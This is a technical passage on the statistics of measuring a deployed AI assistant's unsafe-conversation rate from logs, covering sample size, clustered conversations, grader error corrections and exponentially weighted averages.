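The chance that an assistant with a particular true rate passes is the power of the test. To plan for it, the operator chooses a plausible true rate p1 below the limit p0, then finds a sample size at which such an assistant would usually pass. In a large sample, a declaration requires the observed rate to be at least 1.645 standard errors below p0, using the standard error of an assistant at the limit. The observed rate of an assistant at p1 falls below this threshold 80% of the time if the threshold is 0.842 of its own standard errors above p1. Equating the two expressions for the threshold gives:

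p0 − 1.645√(p0(1 − p0)/n) = p1 + 0.842√(p1(1 − p1)/n)

Solving for n:

n = [(1.645√(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.842√(p1(1 − p1)))/(p0 − p1)]²

With a limit of 1% and a true rate of 0.5%, an 80% chance of passing requires about 1,990 interactions. For a 90% chance, replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula raises the requirement to about 2,580.

Kalra and Paddock use a simpler formula, which in effect puts p1 under both square roots. This makes little difference when the two rates are close. For cars 20% safer than human drivers, their formula gives 11 billion miles and the full one about 13 billion. When the true rate is half the limit, their formula gives about 1,240 conversations. That is too few, because the exact test allows at most six unsafe conversations in a sample of that size, and an assistant with a true rate of 0.5% would pass only 57% of the time.

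The table gives plans from the exact binomial calculation. In every row, an assistant whose true rate is exactly at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time.

| Limit | True rate | Conversations | Most unsafe allowed | Chance of passing | Days at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 299 | 0 | 74% | 0.3 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 473 | 1 | 92% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.25% | 773 | 3 | 87% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 0 | 22% | 0.3 |
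| 1% | 0.5% | 1,941 | 12 | 82% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 14,200 | 122 | 80% | 14 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 2,995 | 0 | 22% | 3 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 19,439 | 12 | 82% | 19 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 29,956 | 0 | 22% | 30 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | about 194,400 | 12 | 82% | 194 |

The required sample grows sharply as the true rate approaches the limit. An assistant with a true rate of 0.8% needs seven times the sample of one at 0.5%, although both meet the 1% limit. An operator whose assistant is at 0.8% might do better to spend the two weeks fixing its most common failure. If an operator grades only a random tenth of the traffic, every figure in the last column is ten times larger.

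Rounding up the sample size can slightly reduce the chance of passing. The test allows 12 unsafe conversations whether the sample is 1,941 or 2,000, so an assistant with a 0.5% unsafe rate passes 82% of the time at 1,941 but 79% at 2,000. This happens because counts are whole numbers, which also makes coverage jump.

The operator doesn't know the true rate when planning, so p1 must be a guess, perhaps based on pre-release tests. A bad guess can make the test longer than necessary or too hard to pass, but it doesn't make a false declaration more likely, because the 5% risk depends only on the limit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* sets p1 to half the limit in its example, which is a reasonable default for a system its developers believe is comfortably safe.

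### Why 30 conversations are not enough

Many people learn that a sample of 30 is large enough for ordinary statistics. MeasuringU's *Do Statistics Really Require 30 Participants?* traces this rule to printed tables. People estimating an average usually have to estimate the spread of the data too, in which case they should use the t-distribution instead of the normal distribution. At about 30 observations the two give nearly the same values, so people could skip the more complicated t-table, and this shortcut gradually became a general rule about sample size.

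The rule was poor advice even in its original setting, because the similarity of two tables doesn't show whether a sample is large enough to detect a difference. *Can I have the CLT, please* (2024) recounts that the psychologist Jacob Cohen learned as a student that comparing groups took at least 30 cases. He later found that 30 people in each group gave only a 47% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

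The rule also fails when the data are skewed. In *It's Time To Retire the "n >= 30" rule*, Hesterberg (2008) found that for an exponential distribution, which is moderately skewed, a 95% t interval needs a sample of more than 5,000 before it misses between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time on each side. Safe-or-unsafe labels at a rate of 1% are about five times as skewed. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, meeting the same standard would take about 25 times as many conversations, or more than 100,000. An operator who uses the exact bound doesn't need that many.

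For the support assistant, 30 conversations provide almost no evidence about whether it meets a 1% limit. An assistant with an unsafe rate of exactly 1% would produce 30 safe conversations in a row 74% of the time, and the upper bound on the unsafe rate after 30 safe conversations is 9.5%.

Thirty makes more sense as a count of unsafe conversations than of all conversations. Kalra and Paddock use the normal approximation only when they expect more than 30 failures, however many miles of driving that takes. At an unsafe rate of 1%, we would expect 30 unsafe conversations in about 3,000, and at 0.1%, in about 30,000. Even then, the margin of error is about 36% of the estimated rate in either direction.

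### Rates too low for any log

Some failures are serious enough that an operator would want a limit of one in a million. Declaring a rate below that takes about 3 million conversations without a failure, or more than eight years of the support assistant's traffic. The operator will probably replace the underlying model several times in that time, and evidence about the old model doesn't automatically apply to the new one. A provider with 100 million conversations a day could collect 3 million in under an hour, but would still need a grader that almost never makes mistakes to grade them all.

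Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a flight system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years, and a single failure would be far too little evidence for a precise estimate.

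Developers could try to shorten testing by extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as they fix bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on an experimental program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the later bugs would appear so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The calculation also assumes that a trend seen at high failure rates continues at rates too low to observe.

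Operators can also estimate a low failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards, but this assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If three versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, two of them should fail together about once in several billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would still probably show no joint failure, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than independence predicted. An operator makes a similar assumption when multiplying a 1% unsafe rate by a filter's 1% miss rate on a benchmark to claim a rate of 0.01%, because the requests that mislead the assistant may also mislead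 the filter.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. They showed that if a system has run for some time without failing, an observer with no prior beliefs about its failure rate should give it only an even chance of running that long again. By the same reasoning, after 299 safe conversations there is about an even chance that the next 299 will include an unsafe one. The observer would need to see about a billion hours without failure before giving the system an even chance of running another billion.

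A stronger prior can support a stronger claim, but the prior itself needs evidence. A good record with earlier products gives only limited support. If a development process has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who initially knew nothing about its success rate should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful releases, that is 92%. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a record with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

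Their advice was to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. They cite guidelines for the UK nuclear industry, under which engineers could never assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) for safety-critical software. The support assistant could demonstrate that limit with a month of logs containing no failures. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing while recognising how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. These arguments apply to claims that a particular catastrophic failure will almost never happen, not to limits of 1% or 0.1%. A log with no failures is weak evidence for such claims at any realistic volume of traffic.

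### Sampling and extrapolation

Unlike flight software, language models usually give random responses, so a developer can put the same prompt to a model thousands of times and estimate the chance of an unsafe response even if none appeared in the log. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) did this with the 313 StrongREJECT prompts. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the prompts, but 74% of the prompts produced at least one harmful response in 10,000 random tries.

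Sampling 10,000 responses to every prompt takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, then sampled from the altered model. They weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This corrects for the alteration, so the average estimates the original model's risk. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

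This saving applies to the randomness in the responses, but a live unsafe rate also depends on which prompts customers send. Suppose the rate is 0.1%. If every prompt carries that same risk, importance sampling on a single prompt could measure the rate. If one prompt in 1,000 always gets an unsafe response and the rest never do, sampling more responses per prompt adds nothing, and measuring the rate to within 20% still takes about 96,000 prompts. Real traffic is probably somewhere in between, but risk varies a lot between prompts. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the harmful prompts without trying to defeat the safeguards, the chance of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.02% to 45%.

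Their method also needs the model's weights, which a company that rents a model from a provider won't usually have, and any grader errors carry over into the estimates. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model instead of building an altered one. They repeatedly shift effort towards partly written responses that look more likely to end in the rare event. Other methods treat the prompts as the source of randomness. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates how often random inputs make one particular token the model's top choice. That is closer to a rate over traffic, but it measures a single token rather than whether a grader would call a conversation unsafe.

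Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across prompts instead. For each prompt in a test set, they estimate the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They take the ten highest probabilities, apply a transformation based on extreme value theory, and fit a straight line against the logarithm of the number of prompts. They then extend the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

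A developer can use a forecast that accurate as a warning that a behaviour will probably appear after launch, but not to declare a safety rate, because a forecast of 0.3% with a tenfold error either way covers everything from 0.03% to 3%. The worst prompt's risk is also a different quantity from the average over all traffic. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude, with test and deployment prompts from the same source, and they warn that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which prompts are in the test set. They suggest using the method in monitoring, by tracking the highest-risk prompts as they arrive. For the support assistant, a developer could resample the heater question a few hundred times to find out whether the dangerous reply was a one-in-a-thousand accident or the usual answer.

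## How much do related conversations and grading errors weaken the evidence?

Related conversations can reduce the evidence in a log to a fifth or less of what its size suggests, but a longer log can make up the loss. Grading errors are harder to deal with because a longer log doesn't reduce them. If 0.1% of an assistant's conversations are unsafe and its grader wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, the measured rate settles at about 1.09% as the log grows, which is above a limit of 1%. To correct this, the operator needs people to label some of the conversations. When unsafe conversations are that rare, these human labels supply nearly all of the evidence.

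### Why related conversations count for less

Labels resemble each other for several reasons. An assistant that has agreed to play a character with no safety rules may give ten unsafe replies in a row. One customer may ask about bypassing the same thermal fuse on four different days. Someone may also post a prompt that defeats the safeguards, and thirty strangers may paste it in that evening. Those thirty unsafe conversations provide little more evidence about how often the assistant fails than one of them would.

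Suppose the log consists of clusters of m labels, and any two labels in the same cluster have correlation ρ. Each label has variance σ² = p(1 − p), so m independent labels would have a total variance of mσ². Related labels add ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of labels by it gives the effective sample size. For 10,000 turns in conversations of 20 turns, with a correlation of 0.2 between turns in the same conversation, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the effective sample size is about 2,080. At a true rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.10 if all 10,000 turns were independent.

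If 1% of all turns are unsafe, a correlation of 0.2 between turns in the same conversation means that when one turn is unsafe, any other turn in that conversation has about a 21% chance of being unsafe.

The loss can change a decision. If 70 of the 10,000 turns are unsafe, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 0.85%, which would support a declaration at a 1% limit. Adjusting roughly for the loss, by dividing both the 70 and the 10,000 by 4.8 before computing the bound, raises it to 1.1%, which is above the limit.

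Conversations also vary in length, and long ones reduce the effective sample size disproportionately. To account for this, m in the formula should be the sum of the squared lengths divided by the total number of turns. If 400 conversations have 5 turns each and 100 have 80, the average length is still 20, but m is 65. The design effect rises to 13.8, so the 10,000 turns provide about as much information as 725 independent ones.

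Counting whole conversations removes the dependence between turns but leaves conversations correlated with each other. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that even very small correlations can cause large errors when clusters are large. The support assistant's 1,000 conversations in a day share the same help articles and current attacks. If this gives them a correlation of only 0.002, the design effect is 3, and a week's 7,000 conversations give only as much information as about 2,300 independent ones. An operator could easily overlook a correlation this small, which means that the true rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points around 1%.

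### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

Operators rarely know ρ, but they can estimate its effect from the log. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences into language-model evaluation. Apart from a negligible correction, his formula for n turns with an observed unsafe rate p̂ is:

SE = (1/n) × √(Σ (u_c − m_c p̂)²), summing over conversations c

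Here u_c is the number of unsafe turns in a conversation and m_c is its total number of turns. The bracket is how many more unsafe turns the conversation has than an average conversation of the same length. Squaring it gives extra weight to conversations with many unsafe turns.

The earlier week's log has 7,000 conversations of five replies each, and 70 of the 35,000 replies (0.2%) are unsafe. If the 70 are all in different conversations, the clustered standard error is 0.024 percentage points, the same as the ordinary one. If they are in only 20 conversations, with three or four in each, the clustered standard error is 0.045 percentage points.

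Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the design effect was about 9. On MGSM, which translates 250 maths problems into several languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of a problem. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. The adjustment for related items therefore varies widely between datasets, and an operator can't assume that a design effect from someone else's data applies to its own. The Python library *evalci* (2026) computes clustered errors for evaluations, including those that sample several answers to the same question.

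The cluster bootstrap is an alternative that needs no variance formula. The software draws whole conversations at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original log, then recomputes the unsafe rate. It repeats both steps a few thousand times. The 95th percentile of the resulting rates is a one-sided upper bound. Drawing individual turns instead would break up the conversations and hide the dependence between turns in the same conversation.

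Both methods estimate uncertainty from the differences between clusters, so they become unreliable when there are few clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues expect ordinary methods to work well with, say, 500 clusters of 10 to 50 observations, but not when a few clusters are much larger than the rest. A common adjustment for having few clusters replaces the normal distribution with a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of clusters minus one. For a week of logs clustered by day, which has only seven clusters, this raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 1.96 to 2.45. The theory behind the adjustment assumes clusters of equal size and limited dependence within each one, and a day with a wave of attacks may break both assumptions.

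The jackknife handles uneven clusters better. It leaves out one cluster at a time, recomputes the rate, and measures how much the results vary. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) tested it in simulations with 50 clusters of very unequal size and found it "remarkably robust". The jackknife also shows an operator whether the unsafe rate depends largely on one customer, as it does if leaving that customer out halves the rate.

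If all the unsafe turns in a log of 500 conversations are in two of them, there are only two clusters to learn from. About 14% of bootstrap samples will leave out both and give a rate of 0%. If no turn is unsafe, both methods give an interval of zero width, like the Wald interval. The operator can then count conversations instead. With 500 clean and independent conversations, the upper bound on the share containing any unsafe turn is 0.6%. If the conversations are equally long, the same bound applies to the unsafe rate per turn.

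Bowyer and colleagues also simulated related questions. Clustered normal intervals contained the true rate too rarely in small samples. Intervals from a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate stayed close to their nominal coverage. The Bayesian model had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same kind of model. But when the researchers changed the distribution of the true rates, its coverage generally remained at least as good as that of the normal intervals.

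The operator also has to decide what counts as a cluster. Clustering by conversation doesn't account for repeat customers, and clustering by customer doesn't account for attacks that affect many customers on one day. Two-way clustering accounts for both. It adds the variance from clustering by customer to the variance from clustering by day, then subtracts the variance from clustering by each combination of customer and day, which would otherwise be counted twice. MacKinnon and colleagues caution that the theory for this is still developing. A few days of logs also provide too few day clusters for the method to be reliable.

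### How a grader turns a safe assistant into an unsafe reading

Two rates describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of unsafe conversations that the grader labels unsafe. Specificity (Sp) is the share of safe conversations that it labels safe. If the true unsafe rate is p, the expected reading r is the unsafe conversations it catches plus the safe ones it wrongly flags:

r = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

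Suppose 0.1% of conversations are unsafe, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Those 1,089 flags give a measured rate of 1.09%, and 92% of them are false. If no conversations were unsafe, the measured rate would still be 1%.

More traffic makes the mistake look more certain. After one day, with 11 flags in 1,000 conversations, the 95% Wilson interval is 0.6% to 2.0%, which includes the limit, so the result is inconclusive. After 100,000 conversations, the interval is 1.03% to 1.16%, entirely above the limit, although the true rate is a tenth of the limit. At 1,000 conversations a day, the measured rate would typically be statistically significantly above the limit after a little over five weeks.

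A grader that misses unsafe conversations can hide a rate that is above the limit. If it never flags a safe conversation but misses half of the unsafe ones, an assistant with a true unsafe rate of 1.6% will have a measured rate of 0.8%. With enough traffic, evaluators would then wrongly conclude that the true rate is below a 1% limit.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

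p = (r − (1 − Sp))/(Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, the formula gives the true rate, (1.089% − 1%)/0.89 = 0.1%. It works only if Se + Sp is greater than 1, which means the grader does better than chance. An operator can instead apply the correction to the limit. An assistant with a true rate of 1% would get a reading of 1.89% from this grader, so the operator would compare the raw reading with 1.89%.

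The corrected rate can be negative. If the grader flags 8 of a day's 1,000 conversations, the flagged rate of 0.8% is below the 1% expected from false positives alone, and the formula gives −0.2%. Software usually replaces this with 0%, which an operator could easily take to mean that the day had no unsafe conversations.

In practice, sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. They come from a calibration set, a collection of conversations that both people and the grader have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the interval. If the calibration set contains m₀ safe and m₁ unsafe conversations, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

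[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₁]/(Se + Sp − 1)²

Only the first term shrinks as the log grows, because the other two depend on the number of human labels. In the example, with 200 safe calibration conversations, the standard error never falls below 0.79 percentage points, however much traffic is logged. An estimate of 0.1% would have an upper bound of about 1.4%, so the operator could never declare the rate below 1%. With 1,000 safe calibration conversations, the minimum standard error is 0.35 points and the upper bound is about 0.7%. With 10,000, the minimum is 0.11 points, still as large as the estimated rate.

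Almost all of this remaining uncertainty comes from specificity, because the sensitivity term is multiplied by the square of a very small rate. If the operator uses 99% when specificity in live traffic is really 98.5%, the corrected rate is 0.66%, more than six times the true rate. The design effect also applies to the calibration set, so 1,000 safe conversations that include hundreds of near-identical delivery questions measure specificity less precisely than 1,000 unrelated ones would.

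Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of human labels between safe and unsafe conversations. In this example, it gives about 29 safe conversations for each unsafe one. The rule assumes an accurate grader whose measured rate is close to the true rate. That assumption fails here, and minimising the variance directly gives about 330 to one. Either way, nearly all the labels should go to safe conversations. The operator still needs some unsafe conversations to estimate sensitivity, and can't take them only from flagged conversations, because those exclude the unsafe ones the grader missed.

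In their simulations, which used 1,000 machine labels and 200 human labels, the raw reading's interval almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. But they varied the true rate in steps of five percentage points, so apart from the extremes, they didn't test any rate low enough to meet a 1% limit.

### Many machine labels and a few human ones

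Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the reading without estimating the grader's sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of conversations from the log. The average difference between the grader's labels and theirs estimates the grader's bias, and the operator subtracts it from the reading on the rest of the log. Suppose the reading is 1.09%, and in a random sample of 1,000 conversations the grader flags 11 as unsafe and people flag 1. The estimated bias is 1 percentage point, and the corrected rate is 0.09%.

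A refinement called PPI++ lets the operator choose how much to rely on the grader:

p̂ = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate in the rest of the log − grader's rate in the sample)

This λ is a tuning parameter unrelated to the smoothing weight. Setting it to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the value that minimises the variance in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. In the example, this value is close to 0.08 when the log is much larger than the sample, which is about the same as the share of the grader's flags that are correct.

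Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, and that well-tuned PPI++ has the smallest variance possible without further assumptions. For a safety log, comparing these methods with human labels alone may be more important. The table shows standard errors in percentage points, calculated from Chen and colleagues' large-sample formulas for a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, 1,000 random human labels and unlimited machine labels.

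| Method | True rate 0.1% | True rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| PPI | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| PPI++ | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI both do worse here than ignoring the grader, because its false positives add more noise than its correct flags remove. PPI++ avoids this by giving the grader little weight, but at a true rate of 0.1% it helps only as much as adding about 8% more human labels, compared with 73% more at a true rate of 1%. These figures are useful only for ranking the methods, because at a true rate of 0.1% a random sample of 1,000 contains one unsafe conversation on average, which is far too few for an interval based on a normal approximation.

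Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone. By their formula, a judge with 90% sensitivity needs a specificity above about 99.3% when the true rate is 1%, and above about 99.93% when it is 0.1%. None of the seven language-model judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. At least one met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

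For the support assistant, the simplest solution may therefore be to have people read a random sample. An assistant with a true rate of 0.1% has a 92% chance of passing a test that allows one unsafe conversation in 473 (see the earlier sample-size table). People can read 473 conversations in a few days, and the Clopper–Pearson guarantee then applies without correction, provided the readers are accurate and the conversations are independent. Machine labels become more valuable at stricter limits, which require a much larger human sample, but only if the grader's specificity is high enough.

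### Where the methods disagree

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen even though its variance is higher. They assume that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the calibration set and live traffic but the true rate differs, for example because the calibration set is old or contains extra unsafe conversations. Rogan–Gladen then gives the right answer on average in large samples, but PPI doesn't. If 5% of the calibration set is unsafe, the grader in the example overstates the calibration set's rate by 0.45 points. In live traffic with a true rate of 0.1%, it overstates the rate by 0.99 points. PPI subtracts only 0.45 points from the grader's live rate of 1.09%, which leaves 0.64%, more than six times the true rate.

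Chen and colleagues assume that the human labels come from a random sample of the same traffic, so this problem doesn't arise. They tested the methods on three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena comparisons per pair. They used a random 10% of the comparisons as the calibration set and repeated the split 1,000 times. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were on average 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. The ordinary formula would give an interval only about 0.23 to 0.26 wide from the 41 to 49 human labels alone, so the judges in this test were too weak to add much.

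*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) questions the Rogan–Gladen assumption that a single pair of error rates fits all the answers a judge marks. Two judges marked biology answers from two models. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but Rogan–Gladen with a shared calibration set put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. This happened because the judges were much worse at marking one model's answers than the other's. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model got the direction right but overstated the difference, at about 14 or 15 points.

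This failure could easily affect a decision to roll back an update. If the new version writes longer or more cautious replies, the grader may flag them more or less often even if they are as safe as the old version's. The operator needs new human labels for the new version before blaming it for a higher measured rate. Fiedler also proves that PPI++ doesn't remove this requirement, because its formula reduces to Rogan–Gladen when it reuses another model's calibration set and has to remain unbiased.

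Fiedler recommends reporting Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J, as a check on the grader's quality. A low J is a good warning, but a grader with a high J can still produce mostly false flags when unsafe conversations are rare. The grader in the example has a J of 0.89, far higher than any in Fiedler's biology test, yet 92% of its flags are false. Comparing the false-positive rate with the limit is a more useful check in a safety log.

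Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept some bias in return for less variance. They estimate the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, using the human labels to restrict the error rates to a plausible range. For example, if people have found one unsafe conversation and the grader caught it, the method restricts the grader's sensitivity to between about 35% and 94%. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and a version that takes the grader's confidence into account reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. This makes the method useful for a displayed estimate but less suitable for a declaration, where a small bias towards zero can matter more than a lower average error.

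These papers differ mostly in which human labels they assume the operator has. In live monitoring, the operator can usually draw a new random sample each week, which favours PPI++ or human labels alone. Rogan–Gladen makes more sense when the operator has only an old or deliberately unbalanced calibration set and has reason to believe that the grader's error rates still apply. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* adapts PPI to successive batches of live data, with a guarantee that accounts for repeated checks.

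### Choosing which logs to label

A simple random sample wastes most of its labels on obviously safe conversations. The operator can sample risky conversations more often and still get an unbiased estimate of the rate, as long as every conversation has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the operator weights each label by the inverse of that chance.

The earlier filter picks 100 of the day's 1,000 conversations and catches 8 of the 10 unsafe ones. This time, people label all 100 of these high-risk conversations and a random 90 of the other 900. Each high-risk label counts once and each low-risk label counts ten times. People find the 8 unsafe conversations in the high-risk group and, on average, 0.2 of the 2 in the low-risk group, which becomes 2 after weighting. The estimate is 10 in 1,000 on average, which is the correct rate.

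The daily estimate will be 0.8% on about four days in five and usually 1.8% on the others, because a single unsafe conversation in the low-risk group raises it by one percentage point. Its standard error is 0.42 percentage points, compared with 0.65 for a random sample of 190, so the weighted sample is as precise as a random sample of about 355.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest had run daily for more than a year to measure the share of views that go to content that violates a policy. An item's chance of being sampled rises with its number of views and with a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A small constant keeps that chance above zero even for items with very low scores. A language model then labels the sample using a policy prompt that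 experts have reviewed. People also check a random part of each day's sample, and experts maintain a separate test set.

The estimator divides each sampled item's violating views by the item's selection probability, adds up the results, and divides the total by the same sum calculated for all views. This corrects for the risk score's influence on selection, so a worse risk model should widen the interval but not bias the estimate. In three policy areas, Dobi and colleagues found that the share of violating items in the sample was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high as when they sampled by views alone with the same number of labels.

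Having more violating items doesn't increase precision proportionally, because they carry smaller weights. The Pinterest dashboard therefore shows an approximate effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. This approximation works best when the weights are unrelated to the labels, as with weights that decline with age. It can be too low for risk-based sampling. For the 190 labels above, it gives 110, but the actual effective sample size is closer to 355.

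With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest could typically detect a change of 5.0% to 6.5% in a policy area's average rate from one week to the next, with 80% power. Dobi and colleagues call the formula behind these figures a best case because it treats days as independent. If the correlation between daily estimates were 0.5 for neighbouring days and halved with each further day, a weekly average would have about 2.4 times the variance that the formula assumes.

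Dobi and colleagues describe the Rogan–Gladen correction but leave it out of their main metric to keep it simple, and monitor the labeller's error rates separately. Their confidence intervals therefore cover sampling error but not labelling error. The language model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers', but readers can't tell from overall accuracy whether false positives dominate a rare category. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't check. Inverse weights don't correct false positives either. In the example with 190 labels, a grader with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about one of the 90 low-risk conversations, and that flag would count ten times. Dobi and colleagues found that labelling quality and changes in topic often caused more of the daily variation than sampling did. They concluded that when labelling quality was the limit, more labels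 alone did not make the metric more trustworthy, and the operator had to improve the prompt and have people check more of the results.

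## How does exponential weighting change the estimate and its interval?

Exponential weighting limits how precise a reading can become. At the support assistant's smoothing weight of 0.01, the reading is never more precise than a plain count of 199 conversations, so it can't show that the unsafe rate is below 1%. But it reflects a change in the assistant's behaviour within hours, while a count since launch could take weeks. A smaller smoothing weight makes the reading more precise but slower to react. Unless a correlation is mentioned, the calculations here assume that conversations are independent and the grader makes no mistakes.

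### The update and its weights

If X_t is the label of conversation t (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and A_t is the average after it, the update is:

A_t = (1 − λ)A_{t−1} + λX_t

Write q for 1 − λ. Replacing A_{t−1} with its own formula, then A_{t−2} with its formula and so on, gives:

A_t = λ(X_t + qX_{t−1} + q²X_{t−2} + … + q^{t−1}X_1) + q^t A_0

The conversation j places before the newest therefore has weight λq^j. The half-life, the number of conversations it takes a weight to halve, is ln 2/(−ln q). With λ = 0.01, it is 69 conversations, or about an hour and 40 minutes of the assistant's traffic. The latest 200 conversations then hold 87% of the weight, and those from this time yesterday hold almost none.

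The method is popular partly because it needs little storage. Luxenberg and Boyd (2024) note in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models* that software can update the average without keeping any past observations. They trace the idea to Poisson in the 19th century, and its use in statistics to a 1956 method for forecasting demand.

A single unsafe conversation raises the reading from zero to the 1% limit. If every conversation after that is safe, the reading falls to 0.5% after 69 conversations and to 0.1% after 230. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, will have a reading above 1% about 15% of the time.

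The weighted estimate also depends on the order of events. Suppose 2 of the first 200 conversations are unsafe. If they came 10 and 50 conversations ago, the weighted estimate is 1.7%, after a correction for the starting value. If they came 150 and 190 conversations ago, it is 0.4%. A plain count gives 1% in both cases. When the true rate is constant, the order carries no information about it and the difference between 1.7% and 0.4% is noise, so the weighting helps only if the rate may have changed.

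### Correcting for the starting value

Software often starts the average at an arbitrary value of zero. This starting value, A_0, keeps a weight of q^t, which is still 37% after 100 conversations, so an assistant with a true rate of 1.5% would have an expected reading of 0.95%, below the limit.

Dividing the average by 1 − q^t, the total weight on the real conversations, corrects this. Luxenberg and Boyd include the division in their definition of the average, and the data-analysis library pandas applies it by default through its "adjust" setting. Code that implements the update formula directly leaves it out, so an operator should check which version the dashboard uses. The corrected reading is jumpier at first. If the 50th conversation is the first unsafe one, the corrected reading rises from 0% to 2.5%, while the uncorrected one rises to 1%.

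Another option is to start from a rate the operator believes in. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, describe the standard chart, which starts at the known rate from before any change. The variance of the average after t observations is then:

p(1 − p) × λ/(2 − λ) × (1 − q^(2t))

At a true rate of 1%, this gives a standard error of 0.56 percentage points after 50 conversations, compared with 1.4 for the corrected average. The extra precision comes from the assumed starting rate, not from the log. Such a chart can work well for detecting a departure from a known rate, but an operator can't use it to establish that rate.

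### How much evidence the average holds

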